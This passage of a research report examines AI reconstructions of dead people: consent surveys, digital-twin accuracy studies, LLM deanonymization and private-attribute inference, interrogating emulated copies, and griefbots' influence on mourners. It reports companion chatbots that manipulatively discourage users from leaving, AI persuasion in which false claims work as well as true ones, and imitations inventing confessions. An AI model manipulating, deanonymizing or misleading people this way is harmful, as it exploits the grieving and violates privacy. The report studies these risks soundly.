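| Her wishes are unknown, but her parents agree | 56.8% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| She had refused | 88.9% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| She had agreed | 25.4% | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Ratings averaged about two points higher on the five-point scale when she had agreed than when she had refused. When respondents didn't know her wishes, 77 per cent objected, close to the 89 per cent who objected when they knew she had refused. Respondents did not fully accept her parents' consent in place of her own. A quarter still objected after learning that she had agreed.

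The experiment had no group that never learned her wishes, which the researcher attributed to the budget. It therefore measures the difference between the effects of consent and refusal, but can't cleanly separate the two. Each person also gave a rating before and after learning her wishes, and some may have changed their answer because being asked again seemed to call for it.

While Catherine's wishes were still unknown, respondents also imagined being her and stating a preference before the accident. Of these respondents, 59 per cent would have refused to let their friends reconstruct them, 28 per cent would have agreed, and the rest were neutral. When they imagined being her parents, only 17 per cent would have agreed. With 222 respondents, the margin of error on the 59 per cent is about six and a half points, so a majority of people like these, though possibly a slim one, would probably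 refuse.

The wording may have enlarged that majority. The questions about society's point of view included an instruction to consider "major concerns such as ethics and privacy" but didn't mention comfort to the bereaved alongside them. The words "resurrect" and "android" also suggest something stranger than a chatbot on a phone, which is what most griefbots are. A married man of eighty deciding whether his wife may keep an imitation of his voice after he dies might answer differently from someone imagining a young woman's friends resurrecting her. On the other hand, Catherine's friends meant well, and people who would refuse them would presumably also refuse an employer or an enemy, neither of which the experiment included.

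### Whether the answers support a default of refusal

Most people die without leaving instructions about reconstruction, so any rule needs a default for them. Legal scholars have proposed both a default of refusal, under which nobody may reconstruct a person who did not consent, and a default of permission, under which anyone may reconstruct a person who did not object.

The researcher who wrote Catherine's story compared the two with a simple model, in which stating a wish costs everyone the same amount of trouble, *e*. People state a wish only if they care about the outcome by more than *e*. Written out in words, the result is:

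advantage of a refusal default = *e* × (share who would object − share who would consent) − value of reconstructing those who would do neither

The first part is the time and effort that a refusal default saves. Suppose recording a wish costs the equivalent of $50, and everyone who took a side in the survey cares enough to do it when the default goes against them. Of 100 people, 28 would have to record their consent under a refusal default, at a total cost of $1,400. Under a permission default, 59 would have to record an objection, at a total cost of $2,950. The refusal default saves $1,550.

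The second part concerns the 13 neutral people, whom friends could reconstruct only under a default of permission. If being able to reconstruct them were worth more than about $119 per person to friends and family, the saving would disappear. The researcher replies that relatives who stood to gain so much could pay the person for consent in advance. That is hard to imagine in Catherine's case, since nobody negotiates over the android of a healthy woman in her twenties. The survey also recorded which side people took but not how strongly they felt, so it doesn't show how many would go to the trouble of objecting. Those who mind a little, but less than *e*, would end up reconstructed against their wishes under a default of permission.

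*Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) reviews experiments and comparisons between countries and over time. It finds higher rates of consent to organ donation, and of donation and transplantation, where the law presumes consent, although the default is only one of many factors. A country that presumed consent to reconstruction would probably record few objections, and its government might take this as proof that people approved. Asking people before any default exists, as the Catherine experiment did, would be safer, but their answers might change once a law made one choice look normal.

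People's behavior offers slight evidence that they would refuse reconstruction. A company called Eternime offered customers the chance to prepare their own digital clones while they were alive, but it attracted few of them. Start-ups fail for many reasons, however, and people who would like to be reconstructed may still put off any task that involves thinking about their death. The same reluctance would keep people who object from recording their objection. This is a reason to make refusal the default, since people who want to be reconstructed have more motivation to record their choice.

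On balance the answers favour refusing by default, at least for private people in the United States. The stronger evidence is not the 59 per cent but the fact that only 11 per cent thought it acceptable to go ahead without knowing. Slanted wording is unlikely to explain all of such a lopsided result.

### How far to trust either kind of answer

Both surveys used people who sign up to answer questions online for compensation, and neither sample represents a whole country. The Catherine experiment lost about a third of its respondents to two comprehension questions, while the punishment survey lost two-thirds. The Catherine experiment's losses are less worrying because it didn't compare nations.

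People who say that evil people should suffer forever are judging unnamed strangers. They risk nothing by saying so and have no way to act on the judgement. People who say they don't want to be reconstructed are talking about their own affairs and could put the wish in writing that day, so their answers are better evidence of what they want. These answers are not much better at predicting what people will do, because people who say they value privacy often do little to protect it, and legal scholars argue that a version of this gap persists in the data people leave behind when they die.

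Nobody can picture unbearable pain without end, and few Americans in 2023 had talked to a griefbot, so both groups were judging something they had little or no experience of. Views on griefbots are more likely to change, because people can try one. In the Catherine experiment, when Catherine's wishes were unknown, respondents rated the reconstruction slightly more acceptable, by about 0.15 points, for each step up a five-step scale of AI use and understanding. If familiarity is part of the reason, and not just the kind of person who takes up AI early, some of the opposition may fade as imitations of the dead become common.

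## Experiments on predicting a person and recovering their secrets

Someone who wants to interrogate a dead person needs a reconstruction that answers as the person would have. Nobody can check those answers with the dead, so researchers test the method on living volunteers. They give a language model some data about a volunteer, tell it to answer as that volunteer, ask the model and the volunteer the same new questions, and compare the answers. They call the imitation of the volunteer a "digital twin".

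### How well a twin matches its original

In the best-known experiment, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

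The model chose the participant's own answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for random choice. Participants matched their own earlier answers only 81 per cent of the time, so Park and colleagues divided 69 by 81 and reported a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent. A model given only a participant's age, gender, race and political views scored 71 per cent on the same scale. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) treats the gap of roughly 15 points as the best existing estimate of what an interview adds to a demographic stereotype. It warns that matching questionnaire answers is a narrow test, because nobody who knew the participants judged how closely the model resembled them.

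Park and colleagues repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It matched 60.4 per cent of participants' answers when given only their demographics and 69.4 per cent when given their interviews, so a better model hardly improved on the original result. Adding the participants' answers to other surveys raised the score to 72.8 per cent. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

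The interviews didn't help predict participants' choices in five economic games, in which they decided, for real money, how much to share with or trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played a second time.

Later studies have mostly been less encouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. It reported 72 per cent accuracy for twins built from the data, but didn't compare them with a model given only demographic facts. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people. Twins given all the data scored 0.748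 and twins given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that chance could easily explain. A model with no personal data scored 0.734. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even random answers scored 0.629.

The full data did help a little with telling people apart. For each question, Peng and colleagues checked whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The correlation was 0.20 with the full data and 0.15 with demographics. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

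Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well without capturing anyone in particular. They split each answer into three parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's lasting difference from the average + noise

Most people say that their family matters to them, so a program that predicts this of a dead man will probably be right without any information about him. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The model's predictions accounted for only 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in how people differed from the average.

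Some of that variation is noise, which no method could predict. Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which the same people had answered the same questions twice, and found that 61 per cent of the variation was lasting. Most of this lasting variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than other people do and coriander less. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answer recovered 58 per cent. Training two models on people's answers made them worse at recovering it.

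An interrogator wants to learn exactly these differences, because a question that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether a father loved his children, reveals little about a particular dead man. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found the same weakness when they simulated members of a Dutch household panel. The best of three recent models matched 53.6 per cent of a person's later answers when it could search their earlier ones, and 51.5 per cent when it worked from background facts such as age and income. The simulations were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers.

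Records of how somebody behaves may predict them better than questionnaires. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) used recorded calls between strangers. The researchers built each person's twin from their other calls, let the twins of two people talk, and predicted from that conversation whether the real people had liked each other. Across 355 pairs, the simulated conversations predicted liking better than questionnaires and each person's past ratings. Training the model on the speech of the person it simulated didn't help.

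Users judge a griefbot by talking to it, but only small studies have tested how well such systems imitate a person in conversation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built from ten years of one author's messages. In each round, a friend or colleague of the author chatted with two unnamed partners and had to say which one was the author. When the partners were the system and another friend posing as the author, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When they were the system and the author, the judges chose the author in 13 of 20. Coin tosses would produce splits at least that uneven about a third and a quarter of the time, respectively, so either result could easily be due to chance.

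The rules also kept the judges from asking questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", so the game tested imitation of the author's manner and not recall of their memories, which an interrogator would want. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which imitations of a volunteer failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. An imitation may therefore be most convincing to people who never knew the person, such as a court or a journalist.

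| Study | Subjects | Data on each | Score | Better than demographics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, newest version | 1,052 Americans | Two-hour interview | 69.4% exact matches | Yes, by 9 points |
| *Twin-2K-500* | Over 2,000 Americans | Over 500 answers | 72%, with credit for near misses | Not compared |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 of the same people | The same answers | 74.8%, with credit for near misses | Not in accuracy; slightly in correlation |
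| Jia and colleagues | 500 Dutch people per task | Earlier survey answers | 53.6% exact matches | Yes, by 2 points |
| Ahn and colleagues | Four existing datasets | Varies | Below the average answer in all four | Yes in the dataset where they varied the data, but still weak |
| *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* | 355 pairs | Their other calls | Predicted real liking | Compared with questionnaires and past ratings, and better |

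Nearly all these subjects were living volunteers, so the results overstate how accurately the same methods would predict the dead. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that the main twin studies depend on data that researchers collected for the purpose. Few people leave behind a two-hour interview about their lives, and the dead can't answer the same questions again two weeks later to show how much of a mismatch comes from their own inconsistency. The tests also leave out whatever the volunteers wanted to hide, because the volunteers supplied the answers themselves.

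### Simulated leaders and customers

Governments and companies are already using imitations of people to predict what those people will do. The CIA has made chatbots that imitate foreign presidents and prime ministers, which its analysts talk to in order to predict how the real leaders will behave. Afisha Daily's *ЦРУ разработало ИИ-клоны мировых лидеров и общается с ними*, a Russian account of a *New York Times* report from January 2025, reports that the chatbots took about two years to develop. *В ЦРУ ИИ "клонировал" Путина, Си Цзиньпина и других мировых лидеров*, on the Russian military news site vpk.name, adds that they draw on both secret intelligence and public information, and that analysts use them every day.

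Both accounts quote the agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praising how quickly and cheaply it had put the tool into use, but neither mentions any test of whether the forecasts came true.

Al Jazeera's *"نسخة رقمية" لبوتين في مختبرات أمريكية* summarises an article by Andrei Klintsevich, who heads a Russian centre for the study of military and political conflicts. He makes the more serious claim that CIA staff practise pressure and blackmail on copies of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to find out which threats make them give way. He cites no evidence, and he was urging Russia to build its own AI systems. The idea is plausible enough, though, and it would work the same way on an imitation of a dead opponent whose successors think as he did.

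The experiments give reasons to doubt such forecasts. A negotiation between leaders is more like the economic games than a questionnaire, and in the games, predictions based on a two-hour interview were no better than guessing the average. Leaders are also unusual people, and Jia and colleagues' twins were worst at predicting the answers of unusual people. But the CIA has far more material on Putin than Park and colleagues had on anyone.

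General chatbots are also giving political forecasts. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* relays a *Time* report that Donald Trump asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react if he captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok predicted that many would welcome it. American forces seized Maduro weeks later and people celebrated in the streets, though The Daily Beast calls the aftermath considerably messier than Grok predicted. Grok was forecasting a country's mood, not imitating one person, and one forecast isn't enough to tell skill from luck.

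Companies sell simulated customers to other companies. Peng and colleagues mention Simile, a start-up based on Park's work that raised $100 million, and others valued at around $1 billion. Their own study suggests how accurate forecasts from simulated customers might be, though it did not test these companies' products. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so a whole population of twins was about as accurate as a sample of ten real people.

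### What ordinary text gives away

Surveys ask for opinions, but an interrogator may want facts that the person never meant to reveal. Language models can infer many of these from posts that don't state them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post about traffic at the "Industrial Area roundabout", a mall crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and paying 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks. Together these details point to Qatar. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010, which suggests a birth date between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s.

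In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of doing this automatically on 269 invented users whose posts hinted at attributes such as age, income, occupation and place of birth. The methods were right 87 to 89 per cent of the time, counting less precise answers such as an age range that included the true age. Posts by real people are noisier. For 208 Reddit users, the researchers had reliable records only of age and sex, and their own method got 85 per cent of those right. This is impressive for age, but a random guess at someone's sex is right half the time. Nobody has shown that models do as well on real people's incomes or illnesses.

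Models can also find out who wrote an anonymous text, which matters because people often confide under a false name what they wouldn't say under their own. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their real identities, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and set a language model with web search to find them. It correctly named 226 of them, and 90 per cent of the names it offered were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, because they hadn't tried to hide their identities.

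The newest results show the same pattern of high scores on test data and lower ones on real text. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people, without their names. The best systems identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Three models identified 15 to 28 per cent without searching the web, so they had evidently learned facts about these people in training. But when Wen and Li searched 1,250 genuine anonymised interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The true number may be higher, since nobody has published the interviewees' names.

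Conversations with chatbots are a newer kind of trace. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous conversations with earlier ones by known users. They linked at least one conversation to its author for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 programmers, but for no more than about 10 per cent of users in a general collection. At that setting, the method also wrongly matched a tenth of the people who weren't in the known group.

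A builder could use these methods to find a dead person's anonymous accounts and add them to the file, giving the reconstruction real secrets in the person's own words. Lermen and colleagues tried a version of this task, matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They found 45 per cent of the true matches, and one in a hundred of the matches they reported was wrong. Unlike a living person who learned of the attempt, a dead person could not object or close the account.

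### Secrets that left no trace

Someone who has never seen a reconstruction's file can learn anything in it by questioning the reconstruction. Kiriluk's imitation, for instance, draws on his private letters. A stranger who could chat freely with a system like that might get it to repeat them, but would be much less likely to learn a secret that nobody recorded.

The reason is a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Let S be the secret, T everything the builder used (the traces and general knowledge about people), and R the reconstruction. If the builder had no other source of information about S, then

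I(S; R) ≤ I(S; T)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that the reconstruction can't contain more information about the secret than the material it was built from, however powerful the computer. The same limit applies to its answers, because it produces them from that material.

Suppose a man chose a four-digit PIN at random and never wrote it down. His traces contain no information about it, so I(S; T) is zero and I(S; R) must be zero too. His reconstruction may reply "4071" at once, in his usual tone, but it has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, the same as a stranger guessing.

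Few people choose a PIN at random, so a person's habits can help the builder guess it. If there were a one in five chance that the man had used one of ten family birthdays, all equally likely and mentioned in his letters, each date would have a 2 per cent chance of being right. Three attempts at a cash machine would then have a 6 per cent chance of success. A thief with the same letters and no reconstruction could do just as well.

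Traces can also be partial evidence for a secret. Suppose that 5 per cent of married men like this one have had a hidden affair, and that his messages contain something ten times as likely if he had one as if he didn't, such as unexplained weekends away. Before anyone reads the messages, the odds of an affair are 5 to 95. The messages raise the odds tenfold, to 50 to 95. That is a probability of 50/145, or about 34 per cent, so he was still more likely to have been faithful.

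Even a perfect reconstruction of the man could not improve on this estimate. If it answered yes when asked whether he had an affair, the probability that he had one would still be 34 per cent, because its answer would come from the same messages already used in the calculation.

The limit protects less than it may seem to, because clues add up. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability from 34 to 84 per cent. A model can read all of a dead man's 200,000 messages, which perhaps nobody has had the patience to do, and notice that he visited the same town every spring. The inequality caps how much information the traces contain, and present models probably extract less than is there. Ahn and colleagues found that a simple statistical method, which could also learn from other people's answers, extracted two to three times as much from the same records as the language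 model did.

A far more powerful method would not remove the cap either. An AI that could generate every human mind consistent with the man's traces would produce minds with every possible PIN and have no reason to prefer one of them. Turchin's simulation of a whole life would have the same problem, since it fills gaps at random. A newly found diary would raise the cap, but a human reader could learn the same thing from it.

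### Questioning many copies

An investigator might run 100 copies of the man's reconstruction and find that 90 of them admit to the affair. This shows only how strongly the model tends to answer yes. All 100 copies drew on the same file, so their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability of an affair is still 34 per cent. Another company's reconstruction would add almost nothing if it used the same messages. Corroboration would have to come from outside the file, such as from a hotel's records or a living witness.

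A brain emulation would be different because its builder would work from the brain itself. If the scan captured the man's memories, they could include the PIN and the affair, even if he had never told anyone. The inequality would still hold, but T would contain the secret.

The interrogator could also start again from the same saved state as often as he liked. Each new copy would have no memory of earlier attempts, so unlike a prisoner, it could not learn from them what its captors know or which of their promises are false. The interrogator could threaten one copy, befriend another, and tell a third that his wife had already confessed. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts would succeed is more than 99 per cent.

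Comparing emulated copies could expose an improvised lie, because copies questioned differently would probably invent different details. It wouldn't expose a false memory, or a story the man had rehearsed before he died, since every copy would repeat it. A copy in pain might also say whatever would end the pain. The interrogator could be sure of an answer only if he could check it, for example by typing in the PIN.

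### Invented confessions

With today's imitations, interrogation is more likely to produce a false secret than a true one. In Wen and Li's tests, more than half of the names offered by the six strongest systems with web search were wrong. Of the names these systems rated as high-confidence, 89 to 97 per cent were right. But Wen and Li could check this only because they knew the true identities, and the ratings weren't reliable for every model. Without web search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave high ratings to a larger share of its names, but the share of its "very high" names that were right fell from 99 to 55 per cent.

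A reconstruction that answers questions about unrecorded events similarly has little to go on, and nobody can check its answers. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tend to fall back on stereotypes about people of the same description. If investigators ask the imitation of a dead man with a criminal record about an unsolved burglary, it may confess because the model associates men like him with burglary. The confession would then reflect the investigators' own prejudice.

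Persistent questioning makes this worse. If the imitation of the married man says yes to the affair about one time in three, someone who asks it ten separate times has a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one confession, and can publish only that one. The imitation might add a name and a place because good stories include such details, and the woman it names may be alive.

The confession of an affair would be more believable because the other details would be accurate. The imitation would have his jokes, his spelling and his children's names, all taken from the traces, and his widow could confirm these but not the affair.

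## Studies of how a reconstruction influences survivors

A widow who believes a false confession like this might confront the woman named in it or change her will. This could happen without anyone planning it. But whoever controls the griefbot can also choose what it tells her, and she has several reasons to take its advice.

A widow who relied on her husband's judgement for decades may give some of that trust to a program that talks like him. The program has the family's history on file, so it can mention at a convenient moment that he always thought their son careless with money. It may use his voice, and it answers at three in the morning, when her friends are asleep. Its provider may earn more the longer she keeps using it. In *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?*, the management scholar James Muldoon argues that a griefbot someone can't stop visiting could benefit the company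 and harm the mourner.

Researchers have tested parts of this, but mostly with strangers or invented characters in place of the dead.

### Conversations with one's own dead

The closest study so far is *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), in which sixteen bereaved people aged 22 to 50 chatted with imitations of someone they had lost. Ten had lost a grandparent, and none had lost a husband or wife. Each participant first described the person's character and way of speaking. A researcher then pasted the participant's messages into GPT-4, checked the replies and sent them back through a chat window, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. Participants spent about 20 minutes with a version that spoke as the dead person and about 20 with a version that described the person as a family archivist would.

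Most participants found the first-person version closer and more moving. One woman felt she was getting the closure she had needed. Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the program for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. A few preferred the third-person version, and one of them found the first-person version "almost too real". The imitation of a stepfather had the facts about him right, but a wrong greeting spoiled it.

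Participants' behavior is better evidence of influence than their preferences. Several called the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself, so a notice that the program isn't the dead person may not stop people from treating it as that person. One man asked the reconstruction of his grandfather whether he was on the right path in life, and thought the answer sounded like his grandfather. Participants also asked about things they had forgotten or never known. The program had to make up those answers, so survivors might accept false family history even from a well-meaning provider.

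Many participants feared that regular use would make people dependent, though they worried more about others than about themselves. One thought her brother, who was still struggling with the death months later, could become addicted to looking for an explanation.

The participants volunteered for a single session in which a human checked every reply, and nobody measured whether they behaved differently afterwards. The paper is also inconsistent about who some of them had lost. One woman's relative is a grandmother in the list of participants, a mother in one passage and a sister in another, so individual quotations deserve some caution.

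Reports from outside the laboratory are just as mixed. The London journalist Lottie Hayton, who lost both parents in 2022, found her simulations of them distressing and felt they cheapened her memories. Muldoon interviewed a Chinese content creator, Roro, who found it healing to base a chatbot on her late mother's life and make it gentler and more attentive than her mother had been. Roro chose these changes herself, but a provider could also make them, and many people would find a kinder mother harder to refuse.

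Opinion studies have found both hopes and fears about reconstructions. Participants in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* expected griefbots to ease sudden loss and make death less frightening. Nursing students in *Possible Health Benefits and Risks of DeepFake Videos* saw some therapeutic value but feared that people would refuse to accept the death and come to depend on the program. *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* describes the bereaved as torn between acknowledging a loss and denying it. If so, a program that keeps answering in the dead person's manner could plausibly strengthen the denial.

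### Programs that make it hard to leave

Dependence is worth money to a provider, and some chatbots already produce messages that discourage people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an audit of six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. On each app, a language model played the user in 200 conversations and said goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies were manipulative overall, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The audit can't establish whether the companies wanted these replies or the models learned to produce them in training, but Flourish is evidence that a provider can avoid them.

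De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Jessie needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
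| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Jessie wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated, often politely, that they wanted to leave.

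In another experiment, people who only read the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to quit the app or criticise it to others than people who read a neutral farewell. The tactic that kept people longest therefore seems to harm the provider least.

That tactic would probably carry over to a griefbot, because many mourners would badly want to hear one more thing from a dead father. The effect of guilt is harder to predict. De Freitas and colleagues hadn't expected guilt to matter after a 15-minute acquaintance, but a daughter who missed her mother's last hours may feel guilty before the program says anything. She might stay much longer than Jessie's users did, or she might find the message grotesque and delete the program. The experiments also measured only a minute or two of chatting, and it is easier to keep someone talking than to get her to spend money.

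### A familiar voice

A few seconds of recording are now enough to clone a voice, and people might trust whatever speaks in the voice of someone they trust. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this. Seventeen German-speaking students rated their lecturer's personality from memory, then rated a virtual character that spoke once in a clone of the lecturer's voice and once in a clone of a stranger's. Sixty-five followers of two social media creators did the same with the creators' voices. If the familiar voice carried over the person's qualities, the character's ratings should have moved closer to the person's.

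Among the students, this happened for likability and agreeableness. Among the followers, it happened only for extraversion, and trust did not change significantly. Kuch and colleagues tested eight qualities in the second study without correcting for the number of tests. Eight independent tests at the usual threshold have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result by luck alone. Participants often complained about the character's stiff face or a voice that didn't fit it.

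This result is reassuring about putting a trusted voice on an unrelated character, but less so about griefbots. The character never claimed to be the lecturer, while a griefbot imitates the dead person's manner and perhaps face, as well as the voice. Kuch and colleagues played clips of less than a minute, and they expect that family voices may have different effects.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls within seven pairs of relatives and friends, using a cloned voice and a caller ID that the recipient trusted. The researchers concluded that the combination was highly persuasive, especially for a supposed family emergency. Participants could think of no immediate defence except a secret family codeword. Because the study was small and combined both cues in one call, it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the caller ID.

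The recipients also had reason to think that a living relative needed help. The scam wouldn't work in that form on a widow, because she knows that her husband is dead and can't be under arrest. For another version to work, she would have to be willing to follow the wishes of someone she knows isn't there, as many people do when they honour the dead.

### Persuasion by argument

An AI can also change minds without impersonating anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in June and since revised, compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the models moved ratings about 14 points further towards the assigned view, elite competitive debaters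 about 8 and professional canvassers about 7.

The researchers also let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or a canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

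A griefbot couldn't easily use that advantage, because a convincing imitation of a man who sent short texts has to be brief. One of Manning's participants complained that long replies read like email and didn't feel like talking to her relative. But even the slowed-down models matched the coached debaters, who had moved people by nearly 10 points, and a brief griefbot might also have the authority of the husband it imitates.

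It is unknown whether a dead person's authority would make a reconstruction more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used strangers as persuaders, and they caution that AI may have no advantage over people the audience knows and trusts. They also did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A widow talking to a reconstruction of her husband knows that it is a machine, which might make her more sceptical.

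The effects weakened over time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the average shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation. This fading matters less for a will, which a widow might sign the same week and never look at again. A griefbot can also repeat its argument every evening, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

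### Advertising in a grandmother's voice

The best-known account of a griefbot that sells things is fictional. Cambridge ethicists Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska invented the MaNana service using design fiction, a method in which researchers write a plausible story and make props for it, such as fake websites. In an interview for Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska adds that the griefbot recommends the delivery service when the granddaughter asks for the carbonara recipe she and her grandmother used to cook.

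In one of two other stories they wrote, summarised in Popular Science's *AI ethicists warn of ‘digital hauntings’ from dead loved ones*, a dying mother leaves a deadbot for her eight-year-old son. As the deadbot adapts to his replies, it begins to suggest that they meet in person. In the other, an old man secretly pays for a 20-year subscription, and after his death his children can't suspend the service.

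These stories describe harms worth testing for, but they are not evidence that any company does such things or that doing them would work on anyone. The carbonara story is the most useful because the recommendation answers a question about a shared memory, and the granddaughter might not recognise it as an advertisement.

### An experiment that could settle it

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a reconstruction of a participant's relative changes what the participant buys, how they vote or what they put in their will. An experiment could test this with little risk if nothing important depended on the participant's choice.

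The researchers would reconstruct only people who had agreed to it before they died, for example hospice patients who recorded material for the purpose. They would recruit adults whose loss was not recent, and a clinician would screen out anyone in severe grief. All participants would know in advance that the program was an imitation and that the researchers had written some of its suggestions.

Each participant would get £20 to divide between two equally reputable charities. During an ordinary conversation, the program would recommend one of them, chosen by coin toss. If the recommendation had no influence, the recommended charity would receive half the money on average. Participants could also cast a real vote, with a harmless result, on which charity should get a larger grant from the researchers.

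One group would talk to the imitation of the dead person, another to a plain assistant with the same family file, and a third to an assistant with no file. All three programs would give the same reasons at the same length, since the amount of information affects persuasion. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of speaking as the dead person, and comparing the second and third would measure the effect of knowing the family's history.

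Suppose that the share people give to the recommended charity has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 35² ÷ 10² ≈ 192 people

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent and 0.84 sets the 80 per cent chance of detection. Three groups would take about 580 people, many more than Manning and colleagues had but far fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

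Afterwards the researchers would explain which suggestion they had written, let participants change their choices, and delete the imitation of anyone who asked. A counsellor would be available throughout, and an independent monitor could stop the trial.

The advance warning would probably make people more careful, so a finding of no influence would be weak evidence about a provider who gives no warning. A clear effect despite the warning would be strong evidence of danger. Nobody could ethically run the same trial on real wills. Participants could divide an imaginary estate, but evidence about real wills would have to come from families who end up disputing them.

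## Recorded cases of the dead being used today

People have already used imitations of the dead on concert audiences, a judge and an elderly mother. *Artificially alive* (Divon and Pentzold, 2025) analysed 50 such cases from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia. Tom Divon is a media researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Christian Pentzold is a professor at Leipzig University. In an essay on the news site Modern Ghana, they explain that they compared the purposes of the cases and noted who used the imitations, with what data and AI tools. Videos imitating the dead are especially common on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

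They sorted the cases into three modes. "Spectacularization" restages dead stars for entertainment. "Sociopoliticization" brings back victims of violence to testify, protest or commemorate. "Mundanization" is the everyday revival of parents, partners and children by people who miss them. The labels are useful, but an advertisement in which a dead tea expert recommends a company's tea doesn't clearly fit any of them.

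### Whether the dead do any work

Divon and Pentzold's main idea is spectral labour, their term for the value others draw from the data, likeness and emotional pull of dead people who did not agree to it. The study's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificially Alive*, makes a stronger claim, that the dead "are made to work" in all three modes.

Reconstructed dead people don't work in the ordinary sense. An imitation makes no effort, loses no time and has no wages that anyone could withhold. Living people do the work, as in two of the cases below, where a sister writes the words that her brother's avatar speaks and a technician plays a dead man's part in front of a camera.

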